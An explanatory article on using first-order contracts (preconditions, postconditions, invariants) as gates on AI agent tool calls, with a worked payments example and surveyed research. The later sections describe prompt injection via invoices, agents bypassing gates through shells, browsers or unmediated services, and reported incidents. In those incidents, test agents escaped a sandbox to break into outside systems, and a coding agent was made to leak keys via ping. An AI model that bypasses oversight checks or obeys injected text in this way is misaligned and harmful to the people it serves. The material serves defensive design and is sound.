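# First-order contracts on tool calls as guards on AI agents: what they guarantee and what they cannot say about intent

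## Tool calls, contracts and what "intent" means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and issues tool calls to carry out a task. A tool is an operation that other software makes available to the model, such as a database query, an email or a payment. A tool call is the agent's request to run a named tool with given arguments. Because these calls act on real accounts and inboxes, developers want a way to block bad calls without depending on the model to behave well. One candidate is the contract, a software engineering technique that attaches formulas to an operation, some of which must be true before it runs and others afterwards. A gate, a separate program between the agent and the tool, evaluates the formulas and allows or blocks the call.

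A small company might use an AI agent as its accounts assistant. The agent has two tools: `transfer(to, amount)`, which pays money out of the company's account, and `send_email(to, body)`. The account holds 12,000. The company has approved three payees (Northgate Paper, Hale Plumbing and Ostrom Cleaning) and lets the assistant pay out at most 500 in one transfer and 1,000 in one day. The assistant also reads the company's inbox, which receives invoices and all other email sent to the company.

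### How a call leaves the model

The model never runs anything on its own. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop between the model and the application around it:

1. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools.
2. The model replies with a structured request, which holds the name of a tool and its arguments.
3. The application runs the operation.
4. The application sends the conversation back with the result added.
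5. The loop repeats until the model stops issuing calls.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same sequence, again with the application executing the code. To pay Hale Plumbing 450, the assistant outputs a short piece of structured text that names `transfer` and two values. No money has moved when the application receives that text, so a gate can check the call before the application executes it.

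The application cannot always intervene in the interval. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the application usually learns of these calls after they have finished. Only the party that executes a tool can reliably enforce a check before it runs.

### What a schema checks

A model needs information about which tools exist and how to call them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open specification for connecting models to outside systems, gives each tool a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema. A schema describes the names, types and ranges of an operation's arguments and results, but not its effects. A call that satisfies the schema is well-formed. The specification also allows annotations about how a tool behaves, but clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so an annotation is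 a poor substitute for a contract.

Developers can now almost guarantee that a model's tool calls are well-formed. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that restricts the model's sampling to outputs that fit the schema. A booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers then receives the number 2, never "two" or the string "2". OpenAI offers an equivalent setting for schemas that stay within a supported subset of JSON Schema, the usual language for writing them.

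Anthropic's interface enforces only a subset of JSON Schema while the model generates. According to the company's *Structured outputs*, that subset excludes numeric keywords such as `minimum` and `maximum`. Most of Anthropic's helper libraries remove the bound from the schema and write it into the field's description, where the model can read it. Some also check the reply afterwards. A ceiling of 500 on `amount` therefore still needs ordinary code to enforce it.

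Schemas can express more than types and bounds, and *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) shows roughly how much more. Caldeira built a banking tool whose schema requires an approval code for any amount above 10,000. The first request, for 12,500, deliberately omitted the code. The validator reported the missing field, the agent copied the code from its prompt, and the second attempt succeeded. In a weaker version of the tool, which mentioned the rule only in a description, the ledger still refused the payment, but the agent received only "transfer rejected" and could not tell what to fix.

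The validator in that demonstration confirmed that a field contained a particular string, not that anyone had approved the transfer. Caldeira notes that a production system would verify the authorization on the server. The ledger still had to check for insufficient funds, because a schema constrains the arguments of a call and the balance is not an argument. Dates can cause the same problem. One of the example errors in the Model Context Protocol is a departure date that has already passed. Such a date can be well-formed, so detecting the error requires comparing it with the current date.

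### Triples and contracts

To cover the balance, a specification has to refer to the state of the world before and after the call, which is the extra ingredient that contract languages for web APIs add to a schema. The basic notation dates from 1969, when the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, proposed a way to prove things about programs. Hoare wrote P {Q} R, with the program in the middle. The modern habit is to put the braces around the conditions:

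{P} operation {Q}

If P is true before the operation starts, then Q is true when it finishes. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. For the accounts assistant, with b standing for the balance at the outset, one such triple is:

{balance = b and amount ≤ b} transfer(to, amount) {balance = b − amount}

If the account holds 12,000 and the transfer is 450, the postcondition requires a new balance of 11,550. If the precondition is false, the triple guarantees nothing about what happens.

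A Hoare triple also guarantees nothing about an operation that never finishes. Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program starts with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0, and while y ≤ r it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proves that when the program ends, x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. If y is 0, the loop runs forever, but the triple is still true because it covers only runs that end. For the same reason, a payment service that hangs would not violate its postcondition.

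Hoare's rule of composition also gives a triple for two operations in sequence, provided the postcondition of the first is the precondition of the second. For example, if the balance is at least 900, a transfer of 450 leaves at least 450. That is enough for a second transfer of 450, which leaves at least 0. Someone who trusts the two triples can trust the sequence without looking inside `transfer`.

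Bertrand Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, turned this logic into a method for programmers and explained it with the example of a courier in Paris who agrees to deliver a package within four hours. The client must hand over a package of no more than 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. Each party's obligation benefits the other, since the client gets a delivery and the courier need not deal with oversized or unpaid packages. In software, the caller of an operation is the client, and the operation is the supplier, like the courier.

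Meyer's programming language, Eiffel, writes the precondition after the word `require` and the postcondition after `ensure`, and uses `old` for a value as it stood when the operation began. In that style, a contract for the assistant's payments reads:

```
transfer(to, amount)
  require   to is an approved payee
            0 < amount ≤ 500
            paid_today + amount ≤ 1000
            amount ≤ balance
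  ensure    balance = old balance − amount
            paid_today = old paid_today + amount

invariant   balance ≥ 0
```

The last line is an invariant, a formula that must be true before and after every operation but may be false during one. For example, halfway through a transfer between two ledgers, the money may have left one and not yet reached the other, so an invariant on their total would be false at that moment.

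Meyer assigns responsibility for every clause to one side, which also settles where the bug lies when a clause turns out false.

| Clause | Who must make it true | Who may rely on it | Who is at fault if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The caller (here, the agent) | The operation | The caller |
| Postcondition | The operation | The caller | The operation |
| Invariant | Every operation, on finishing, if it was true at the start | Both | The operation that broke it |

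"Fault" here is meant in the debugging sense and doesn't imply malice. If a precondition on `transfer` fails, the developer looks for the cause in the agent's model, its instructions or something it read, and if a postcondition fails, the developer looks in the payment code.

Meyer, though, had in mind callers that a programmer can correct once and then rely on. For such callers, it makes sense to treat run-time checking mainly as a debugging aid that the programmer can adjust or turn off, as Eiffel does, and not to re-test what the caller has already guaranteed, as Meyer argues. A programmer can't correct a language model in this way, because no code determines what its next call will be.

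*On Contracts and Safety* (Teodorescu, 2026) distinguishes operations that are safe if the caller meets the preconditions from those that are "enforced safe", where a check stops the operation before harm results, even if the caller got it wrong. Teodorescu observes that in C++26, whoever configures a build can typically switch the contract checks off, so library authors cannot count on them. An agent needs the enforced kind, with the check somewhere the model cannot disable it. The surest response to a violated precondition is to refuse to continue, which prevents the harm but also leaves the task undone.

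Having checks also doesn't mean they are the right ones. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a language model. In their contracts, the model is the supplier and the surrounding program is the client, whereas in a tool contract the model is the client. For each place, they derived the constraints the job required from a description of the job, without looking at the code, and compared them with the constraints the code enforced. Although 82% of the places had checks both before and after the model call, only 5.3% satisfied every constraint. Those figures do not measure contracts on tools, but the same problem probably applies there, since a gate enforces only the clauses somebody wrote, and these may be wrong or too few.

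### Well-formed, permitted, harmless

Suppose the assistant issues `transfer("Hale Plumbing", "four hundred")`. The call is not well-formed because the amount is text and the schema requires a number. The contract doesn't apply, because "four hundred" ≤ 500 has no truth value.

Now suppose the assistant has already paid out 700 that day and issues `transfer("Hale Plumbing", 400)`. The call passes the schema. The payee is on the list, 400 is below the limit for one transfer, and the account has enough money. But the transfer would bring the day's total to 1,100, which exceeds the daily limit, so the gate blocks it. A better schema for these two arguments would not have helped, because neither argument records what the assistant had already paid.

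On another day the assistant's first payment is `transfer("Hale Plumbing", 450)`. Every clause is true, so the gate lets the call through, and the balance falls to 11,550 as the postcondition requires. The payment is correct if Hale repaired the boiler and billed 450 for it, but if the company already paid that bill last week, it has lost 450 by paying twice.

So a well-formed call may not be permitted, and a permitted call can still do harm. A blocked call can also be harmless. The blocked payment of 400 may have been for a valid invoice, in which case the gate applied the contract correctly but the plumber has to wait until tomorrow to be paid.

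Under Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule, between honest parties, a client who meets the stated conditions is entitled to the result, and the supplier may not add conditions afterwards. A gate that evaluates only the contract therefore has no grounds to refuse a call that satisfies it, however odd the call looks. Meyer reads a contract with no precondition as `require True`. `send_email` currently has no precondition, so its contract permits any well-formed email, including one that sends the company's bank details to a stranger.

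### Whose intent?

When an agent makes a tool call, "intent" can refer to at least three different things, so saying that the double payment went against "the intent" is ambiguous.

One meaning of "intent" is what the user wanted. For Hoare, what matters most about a program is whether it does what its user meant it to do. His method applies only if someone can express those intentions as assertions about the values of variables. "Transfer no more than 500" meets this condition easily, but "Pay what we owe" meets it only if the company keeps a reliable record of what it owes and the formula can refer to that record.

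"Intent" can also mean the outcome that the agent's calls are directed towards, whether or not the user would endorse it. For example, the user may want every invoice paid once, while the assistant in effect aims for an inbox free of payment reminders. Both aims will lead to the same calls for weeks, until a reminder arrives for a bill that the company has already settled. The assistant may then pay the bill again to stop the reminders.

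The people whose text the agent reads have intentions too. Hale Plumbing's office may want its 450 twice, through confusion or dishonesty. A stranger may send an invoice containing an instruction for the assistant, not the staff, to email the account details to an outside address. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In the systems that Weng and colleagues studied, people were often badly placed to notice it, because 73% of the model outputs that steered the program or ran as code went only to the program or to other models, unseen by any person. In six systems, one model's text fed the next in chains of up to twelve steps, so an instruction slipped in early could affect a decision several calls later.

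The three intents can differ within a single call. The sender of Hale's second reminder wants 450. The user doesn't want to pay any bill twice. The assistant may be trying to do what the user wants but mistakenly believe the bill is still open. The gate receives only `transfer("Hale Plumbing", 450)`, which specifies a payee and an amount but none of the three intents. The contract's daily limit still caps the loss at 1,000 a day, whoever is behind the call and whatever they intended. Which harms can a contract prevent regardless of intent, and which can it not detect?

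## Writing a contract as a first-order formula and evaluating it

A gate can only enforce clauses that a program can decide. A program can't yet decide the clause "`to` is an approved payee" because it doesn't specify where to find the list of payees. Ana Ribeiro, a computer scientist at NOVA University Lisbon, has designed languages for specifying this kind of detail for web services. These languages are relevant to agents because many tools mostly just pass calls to a web service.

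A GET request to a web service reads data, while POST, PUT and DELETE requests create, update and remove it. Every response has a numeric status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for "not found", and usually a body of data. Developers often describe a service in an OpenAPI document, which lists its operations, their data types and the codes they can return. Like a tool's schema, the document leaves out the operations' effects. *Invariant-Driven Automated Testing* (Ribeiro, 2026), a thesis completed in 2021, added preconditions, postconditions and invariants to these documents in a language called APOSTL. *Systematic API Testing through Model Checking and Executable Contracts* (Ribeiro, 2026) presented APOSTL's successor, GLACIER, which has shorter keywords and much the same design.

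### Formulas built from reads

Both languages build their formulas from the service's own read operations. To require that player 7 exists, a contract requires that `GET /players/7` return code 200. The checker therefore needs no access to the database or the source code, and anyone who knows the service already knows most of the vocabulary.

| GLACIER | APOSTL | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `res_code(GET ...)` | `response_code(GET ...)` | The status code that a read returns |
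| `res_body(GET ...)` | `response_body(GET ...)` | The data that a read returns |
| `@` | `this` | The current operation, to which the contract belongs |
| `req_body(@)` | `request_body(this)` | The data that the caller sent with the current operation |
| `res_body(@)` | `response_body(this)` | The data that the current operation returned |
| `prev(...)` | `previous(...)` | A value from just before the current operation ran |
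| `for t in C :- F` | the same | F is true for every element t of the collection C |
| `exists t in C :- F` | the same | F is true for at least one element t of C |

The quantifiers `for` and `exists` make these formulas first-order. The rest consists of comparisons (equal, unequal, less than and so on) and the connectives "and", "or" and "implies". APOSTL allows only GET requests inside a formula, because a check should not change the state it is checking. This works only if GET requests have no side effects. An email service that marks a message as read whenever a program fetches it would break this assumption.

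### Two contracts and an invariant

Ribeiro's running example is a service that enrols players in tournaments. Its operation `postPlayer` adds a player, and the GLACIER contract for it has three formulas:

- Precondition: `res_code(GET /players/req_body(@){pid}) = 404`. The part `req_body(@){pid}` takes the player's identifier from the data that the caller sent. The checker inserts it into the address and sends the read. Code 404 means that no player has this identifier yet.
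- Postcondition: `res_code(GET /players/req_body(@){pid}) = 200`. The same read must now succeed, so the player exists.
- Postcondition: `req_body(@) = res_body(@)`. The service must return the same data that the caller sent.

A service that stores the wrong address but repeats the caller's data in its response satisfies all three formulas, because none of them compares the stored record with the request.

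The contract for `deletePlayer` also has three formulas:

- Precondition: `res_code(GET /players/{pid}) = 200`. The player must exist before the deletion.
- Postcondition: `res_code(GET /players/{pid}) = 404`. The player must be gone afterwards.
- Postcondition: `req_body(@) = prev(res_body(GET /players/{pid}))`. The data in the request must equal the player's record from before the deletion.

In the last formula, `req_body` should be `res_body`, because the service returns the record it has deleted and the contract is meant to compare that record with the old one. Ribeiro's APOSTL version of the contract correctly uses `response_body(this)`. A DELETE request normally has no body, so the GLACIER formula compares an empty body with a player's record and is false after every deletion, whether correct or incorrect. The APOSTL formula can distinguish the two, and it was one of two postconditions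 that failed when Ribeiro altered the service to delete the wrong player.

The mistake may exist only in the published listing, since Ribeiro's testing tool reported no errors on the correct version of the service. It still shows a kind of error that no parser would catch, because `req_body` is a keyword that is legal in that position. By contrast, a parser should reject the misspelling of `res_body` as `resp_body` on one of Ribeiro's slides.

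Ecosyste.ms' *magmact-gen* documents MagmaCt, a language that Ribeiro developed between APOSTL and GLACIER. Its standard contract for updates has a subtler flaw. One postcondition requires the data in the request to differ from the old record, so a correct update violates the contract if someone resubmits a player's details unchanged. If the service discards a real change, this postcondition still holds, because the request differs from the old record.

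The tournament service also has an invariant, that no tournament may have more players than places. It is a single formula, which reads in three steps:

- `for t in res_body(GET /tournaments) :-` fetches the list of tournaments and lets `t` stand for each of them in turn.
- `res_body(GET /tournaments/{t.tid}/players).len` uses the tournament's identifier, `t.tid`, to fetch its players and count them.
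- `<= res_body(GET /tournaments/{t.tid}/capacity)` fetches the tournament's capacity and requires the count not to exceed it.

### Evaluating a formula against data

In mathematics, "for every" often ranges over infinitely many objects, and establishing the claim takes a proof. Here it ranges over whatever list the service has just returned. If that list is t₁, t₂, ..., tₙ, the quantifiers are shorthand for long chains of "and" and "or":

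for t :- F(t) means F(t₁) and F(t₂) and ... and F(tₙ)

exists t :- F(t) means F(t₁) or F(t₂) or ... or F(tₙ)

PETIT, the testing tool that Ribeiro built for APOSTL, evaluates a quantified formula one element at a time. It fetches the collection, then substitutes each element's values into the formula and evaluates the result. A `for` stops at the first false result and an `exists` at the first true one.

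This procedure always finishes if the reads do, but it checks only the state it reads. If the capacity invariant is true for 50 tournaments, none of those 50 was overfull when checked. Proving that the service can never overfill a tournament would require reasoning about every state the service can reach, as Hoare reasoned about every pair of numbers that the division program could receive.

The reads for the `prev` operator must happen before the call, because a deleted record cannot be read afterwards. Before PETIT sends the request, it searches the postconditions for `previous`, performs the reads inside each occurrence and saves the results for comparison after the call. The operator can therefore refer only to the state just before the current call.

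### Counting the reads

With 50 tournaments, evaluating the capacity invariant takes one read for the list and two for each tournament, or 1 + 2 × 50 = 101 reads. If each read takes 50 milliseconds and the checker sends them one after another, one evaluation takes about five seconds. A gate that checked the invariant before and after every call would add about ten seconds to each call.

Stopping early helps least when the invariant holds. The checker can return false after three reads if the first tournament on the list is overfull, but it has to go through all 50 if none is.

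Nesting one quantifier inside another multiplies the number of reads, and APOSTL forbids it. One of Ribeiro's examples of a forbidden formula checks that every player on every tournament's list is enrolled, with a separate read for each player on each list. With 50 tournaments of 20 players each, evaluating the formula would take 1 + 50 + 50 × 20 = 1,051 reads.

Checking nested quantifiers takes much less work when the inner formula needs no read of its own. A MagmaCt formula on Ecosyste.ms requires every entry in a table of scores to belong to an existing player. With 50 scores and 200 players, the checker may have to make 10,000 comparisons, but it can fetch each list once and do the rest in memory. Quantifying over pairs can also lead to mistakes. In the same catalogue, a formula meant to ensure that identifiers are unique requires `p1.playerID != p2.playerID` for all players `p1` and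 `p2`. On the usual reading, `p1` and `p2` can be the same player, so the formula is false whenever there is at least one player.

An engineer can often reduce the number of reads by writing the formula differently. Each tournament record in Ribeiro's service contains a capacity and a number of players, so comparing these two fields would take one read instead of 101. But this formula relies on the recorded number of players, which may differ from the actual enrolments if the service has a bug.

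### The accounts contract in full

Suppose the accounts assistant's `transfer` tool sends a POST request to `/transfers`, and the service behind it offers three reads: the approved payees, the balance and the total paid today. The contract from the previous section then becomes:

```
/transfers:
 POST:
  operationID: transfer
  requires:
  - exists p in res_body(GET /payees) :- p.name = req_body(@){to}
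  - req_body(@){amount} > 0
  - req_body(@){amount} <= 500
  - res_body(GET /paid_today) + req_body(@){amount} <= 1000
  - req_body(@){amount} <= res_body(GET /balance)
  ensures:
  - res_body(GET /balance)
      = prev(res_body(GET /balance)) - req_body(@){amount}
  - res_body(GET /paid_today)
      = prev(res_body(GET /paid_today)) + req_body(@){amount}

invariants:
- res_body(GET /balance) >= 0
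```

This version uses a sum in the daily limit, although APOSTL's grammar has no addition or subtraction and none of the GLACIER formulas in Ribeiro's talk uses them. A strict version could avoid the sum if the service offered a read such as `GET /left_today`, but then the service would do the arithmetic and the contract would not check it.

For the day's first payment, `transfer("Hale Plumbing", 450)`, the gate fetches the payees, checks Northgate Paper, then finds a match at Hale Plumbing and stops, so the `exists` clause is true. The other preconditions are also true, so the gate stores the balance and the day's total for `prev` and lets the call through. It then reads both values again to check the postconditions.

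Evaluating the contract as written takes nine reads for this call: three for the preconditions, four for the postconditions and two for the invariant, which the gate checks before and after the call. A gate that reuses results can make only five: the payees, balance and total before the call, and the balance and total after it.

Any of these reads can fail. If the balance request times out, `amount <= balance` has no truth value. The gate can still block a transfer of 700, because that exceeds the limit of 500 whatever the balance is. For a transfer of 450, it must either block a payment that may be fine or allow one that it couldn't check. Blocking is the safer default for payments, but then an outage of the balance service stops all of them.

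Some failures give the formula the wrong truth value. If a fault makes the service return an empty list of payees, `exists` is false and the gate blocks every transfer. If the company had instead written the rule to check a list of forbidden payees, with `for b in res_body(GET /blocked) :- b.name != req_body(@){to}`, an empty list would make the formula true and every payee would pass. Similarly, an engineer might write `res_code(...) != 200` to mean that a record doesn't exist, but a server error (code 500) also makes that formula true.

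### From testing a service to blocking a call

Ribeiro designed both languages to test services. PETIT and its successor ICEPICK, which evaluates GLACIER formulas, generate calls to a service and check it for faults. For ICEPICK, an engineer models the service in TLA+, a language for describing how a system's state can change. A program then explores every reachable state of a small version of the model, and ICEPICK turns the paths through those states into sequences of calls.

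ICEPICK found all three known faults in a faulty version of the tournament service, even with only one player, one tournament and one enrolment. In one fault that Ribeiro highlights, deleting an enrolment left the player on the tournament's own list. The faulty service returned the same status code as a correct one. ICEPICK could detect the fault only by creating a tournament, a player and an enrolment, deleting the enrolment, and checking the resulting state. In a product-configuration service from a public benchmark, ICEPICK reported 97 errors, all caused by missing definitions of the data that requests should contain. However, ICEPICK tested only three services, and the known faults were simple.

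The order of calls mattered in the earlier work too. PETIT found all six faults Ribeiro had planted when it created players and tournaments before trying to update or delete them, but only two when it began with updates and deletions, because there was nothing yet to update or delete. A gate doesn't have to choose which calls to make, since the agent makes them. But the test results don't show how well the same formulas would restrain an agent, because the agent is the caller and may itself be at fault.

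The most obvious change is that a gate must block a call whose precondition is false. PETIT sends the request anyway, because it is testing whether the service will refuse, and reports a fault if the service accepts. SOTERIA, which He, Desai and colleagues built for live agents (*Soteria*, 2026), checks the tool's precondition and the organisation's other rules before every call and blocks the call if it would violate any of them. If the result of a call breaks the postcondition, SOTERIA aborts the whole run, on the grounds that the contract no longer describes the tool correctly.

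A gate also can't clean up afterwards as a test can. PETIT deletes its invented players when it finishes, but deleting the record of a payment doesn't return the money.

The facts in the formula must come from a source that the agent can't alter. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes AGENT-C, a checker that fetches the relevant state from the tools at run time and defines its rules by translating them into first-order logic. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a check that compared a record's current version number with an earlier one to detect whether anything had changed since the agent read it. When the earlier number came from the agent's own proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models wrote down the wrong number and it happened to match the new version. There were no unsafe writes when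 the system around the model had recorded the earlier number.

Timing problems are harder to fix. Suppose the company has paid out 700 today and two copies of the assistant each issue a transfer of 200 at the same time. Each gate reads 700, computes a new total of 900, and allows the call, so the day's total reaches 1,100. Timing can also make a postcondition fail after a correct payment. If a direct debit of 60 leaves the account during a transfer of 450, the balance falls to 11,490 where the formula requires 11,550, and the gate reports a fault.

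Zheng and colleagues tested this problem on 16 infrastructure operations in a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a failed job or granting someone a role. They had a second program change the data in the gap between the check and the write. With a separate check before the write, unsafe writes got through in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check. When the database evaluated the same condition as part of the write, no unsafe write got through. The 45.5% is a worst case, because they forced every change into the gap. When changes arrived at random times, the separate check allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. However, a check in this experiment took a fraction of a millisecond, and a gate that spends five seconds on 101 reads leaves a much wider gap.

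Moving the condition into the write is also faster, with a median of 0.19 milliseconds against 0.30 for the separate check and write. But it covers only facts stored in the row that the write changes. Zheng and colleagues also tried to stop a file from being deleted when another job had just started to use it, which was recorded in a different table. Adding that condition to the write failed in all 100 trials where the two actions overlapped, but the protection worked in all 100 once both programs had to lock the same row first. The company's approved payees could easily be in a different system from its balance, and the two systems would then need similar coordination.

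The gate also needs to tell the agent why it blocked a call. In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, models that received only a notice that a version had changed, followed by a possibly outdated copy of the data, retried the unsafe action after 48.2% of blocks. The rate fell to 1.6% when the message included the false clause and the value the gate had observed.

Even a perfectly timed check tests only the clauses in its contract. Zheng and colleagues prepared five hazards that their contracts didn't mention, such as granting a role after the approval for it had expired, and the gate allowed all five.

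### What the notation cannot state

Some missing clauses are easy to add once someone thinks of them, but others need facts that no read returns. The contract can enforce the daily limit only because the service keeps a running total. To forbid paying an invoice twice, it would need an invoice number among the arguments of `transfer` and a read that lists past payments with their invoice numbers. The clause would then be short:

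`for p in res_body(GET /payments) :- p.invoice != req_body(@){invoice}`

The assistant's tool has neither, so the double payment to Hale Plumbing still satisfies the contract. A rule that the assistant must open an invoice before paying it is even harder to express, because the ledger doesn't record which files were opened. SOTERIA can express such rules because its formulas quantify over a record of the agent's calls.

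An `exists` clause could restrict `send_email` to addresses on the company's contact list, but the body of the email is free text, and APOSTL can do little with it beyond comparing it with another string. A language with a test for "contains" could block any message that includes the company's account number in digits, but the assistant could spell the number out in words. And if the assistant wrote to a customer, "We've changed banks, so please use the details in the attached letter", the formula could compare the characters but couldn't check whether the claim was true or whose account the letter named.

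## Preconditions: checking a call before it runs

The contract on `transfer` protects the company only if the gate evaluates it before each payment. For a single call, this takes five steps. Take the blocked payment of 400 to Hale Plumbing, on a day when the assistant had already paid out 700:

1. The gate intercepts the call. The application passes the request to the gate instead of the payment service.
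2. The gate reads the state that the preconditions mention: the approved payees, the balance and the day's total.
3. The gate evaluates the formulas. The daily limit is false, because 700 + 400 is more than 1,000.
4. The gate returns a reason in place of the tool's result, such as "700 already paid today, so this transfer would exceed the limit of 1,000". If every precondition had been true, it would have forwarded the call unchanged.
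5. The agent replans. The assistant may leave the bill until tomorrow or ask a member of staff. It may also pay Hale 300, which satisfies every clause and leaves the plumber 100 short.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function with three inputs:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

The function calls no language model and changes no data, so the same inputs always produce the same verdict. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) adds the condition that the gate is the only component that can turn a well-formed call into one that runs.

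The check also has to run before the call takes effect. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) distinguishes denying an action before it runs, which stops it, from denying it afterwards, which only withholds the result from the agent. Withholding the result can keep a confidential file out of the model's context, but it can't reverse a payment.

### Rule languages for single calls

Several research groups have designed small languages for rules that a gate evaluates on one call at a time. In the language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, propose, a rule names an event, a condition and a response. A rule for the accounts assistant could read:

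```
rule @unknown_payee
trigger transfer
check   !is_approved_payee
enforce user_inspection
end
```

AgentSpec evaluates the condition before every transfer (`!` means "not"). If the payee isn't on the list, AgentSpec pauses the agent and asks a person whether to go ahead. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or make the model re-examine its plan. The condition is an ordinary Python function that a developer supplies.

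An AgentSpec condition describes when a call is bad, whereas a precondition describes when it is acceptable. So if the developer forgets a case and no AgentSpec rule covers a call, the call runs.

Wang and colleagues tested rules for a simulated household robot. The robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category without the rules and none in any of the ten categories with them, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the result is little evidence of how well rules prevent hazards that nobody foresaw. The rules could also be too broad. In a test on code-writing agents, they flagged 24 programs for unsafe deserialization, which means rebuilding stored objects in a way that may run hidden code, but the researchers inspected all 24 and found them harmless.

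*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite default, blocking any call that no rule allows. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, and the gate checks the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules. If the only rule for `send_email` allows messages to the company's accountant, the assistant can't email anyone else.

Progent's conditions can mention only constants and the call's own arguments. They can cap a transfer at 500 but can't compare it with the balance or the day's total. Progent adapts by changing the rules instead. A language model writes the first set from the user's task and proposes new ones as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. If they wouldn't, Progent adopts the new rules automatically.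 Otherwise, the new rules need approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to divert agents from their tasks. The attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the rules, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the rule updates needed approval. Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from a list of valid options.

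### A caller that nobody can trust

Meyer's contracts assume a cooperative caller. They govern calls between parts of a program and are no substitute for checking data from outside it, such as what a person types. C++26 still treats checks as optional. Teodorescu lists four settings for them: ignore the condition, report a violation and continue, report it and stop, or stop at once without necessarily reporting. Whoever builds the program typically chooses the setting.

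An agent's call is more like outside input than a call from a colleague's code, because something the agent has just read, such as an invoice, may have shaped it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that the rest of the system should treat the model the way an operating system treats a process, as something that may request anything. A gate built on this principle doesn't need to determine whether a bad request comes from an attacker, a mistake or the model's own aims, but it must withstand attempts by the model to bypass it.

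That leads to three requirements. Every route to the effect must pass through the gate, which security engineers call complete mediation. The agent must not be able to alter the gate or its rules. The gate must also read the true state.

Complete mediation is easy to lose. Many agent systems wrap each tool in code that calls the gate. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) points out that if a developer forgets one wrapper, that tool's effects go unchecked and no error appears. Even a careful count of the paths through the gate can be wrong. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gate in an operating system's kernel, first claimed that all 123 paths passed through it, but withdrew the claim after a later count found 16 that didn't. Ten of these needed no verdict, but six could fetch data, send messages or otherwise reach protected resources.

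Sometimes the missing route runs through a service that looks harmless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI ran agents in internal tests with some safeguards switched off. The test environment blocked direct internet connections but let the agents use a shared service for downloading software packages, which could send requests to the internet on their behalf. With no outside attacker directing them, the agents used this service to get online, broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

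The second requirement means that the gate's program, rules and passwords must be stored where the agent's tools can't write. If the assistant could edit the list of approved payees, it could satisfy the contract by adding a name.

Under the third requirement, a gate cannot rely on anything the agent asserts. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate that accepts facts only from tool results and from what the user writes. If an injected instruction makes the agent assert that the user has approved a transfer, the gate does not record the assertion. The user may still write something false, so a gate should rely on the user's messages for what the user wants but not for the account balance.

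### What a shell does to a narrow contract

Suppose the company gives the assistant a third tool, `run_command(command)`, so that it can rename and sort attachments. The tool is a shell, which runs a line of text as a program. If the payment service accepts requests from the machine running the shell, a command can request a payment of 5,000. The gate doesn't evaluate the contract on `transfer`, because the agent made the payment without calling that tool.

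A contract on `run_command` can't easily stop commands from reaching the payment service. It could forbid commands that contain the service's address, but a command can run a script that builds the address from pieces. Deciding what an arbitrary program will do is much harder than comparing an amount with 500.

Lists of approved commands have failed in practice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds. An instruction hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and then ping an address that contained them. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that restrictions in three command-line agents applied only to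 individual tools, so a shell could bypass them, and that all three agents could edit their own configuration.

A browser causes a similar problem. When the assistant pays through the bank's website, the last call may be `click(640, 410)`. The arguments give only a position on the screen, so the contract has no payee or amount to check. Shi and colleagues suggest limiting an agent to certain regions of the screen, but the button shown in a permitted region can change.

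One response is to block whatever the gate can't analyse. *LEANGUARD* (2026) does this for general shell commands and for market orders that don't state a price. This is safe, but it makes a shell nearly useless. *Stop Means Stop* recommends having the operating system deny the tools all network access except through the gate. The company could also keep the payment service's password in the gate, so that the service would reject any payment request composed by a shell command. *Metis* (2026) argues that if some routes remain open, a gate should at least report which ones it covers.

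### Silent violations at an airline

Reddy and colleagues measured the effect of gates when the tools themselves are permissive. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers who want to cancel or change bookings. The agent must follow a written airline policy that the tools don't enforce. For instance, the cancellation tool may check only that a reservation exists before cancelling it, even if the policy forbids the cancellation. The benchmark scores the final state of the database.

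The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model. In 78% of its failures, the database ended up wrong even though no tool had reported an error. The agent could tell the customer that everything was fine, and the airline would see nothing unusual in the transcript.

The researchers then added four gates, short Python functions that each check a proposed change against one rule. Over 50 tasks with five attempts at each, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). When they repeated the experiment with 15 new attempts per task, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

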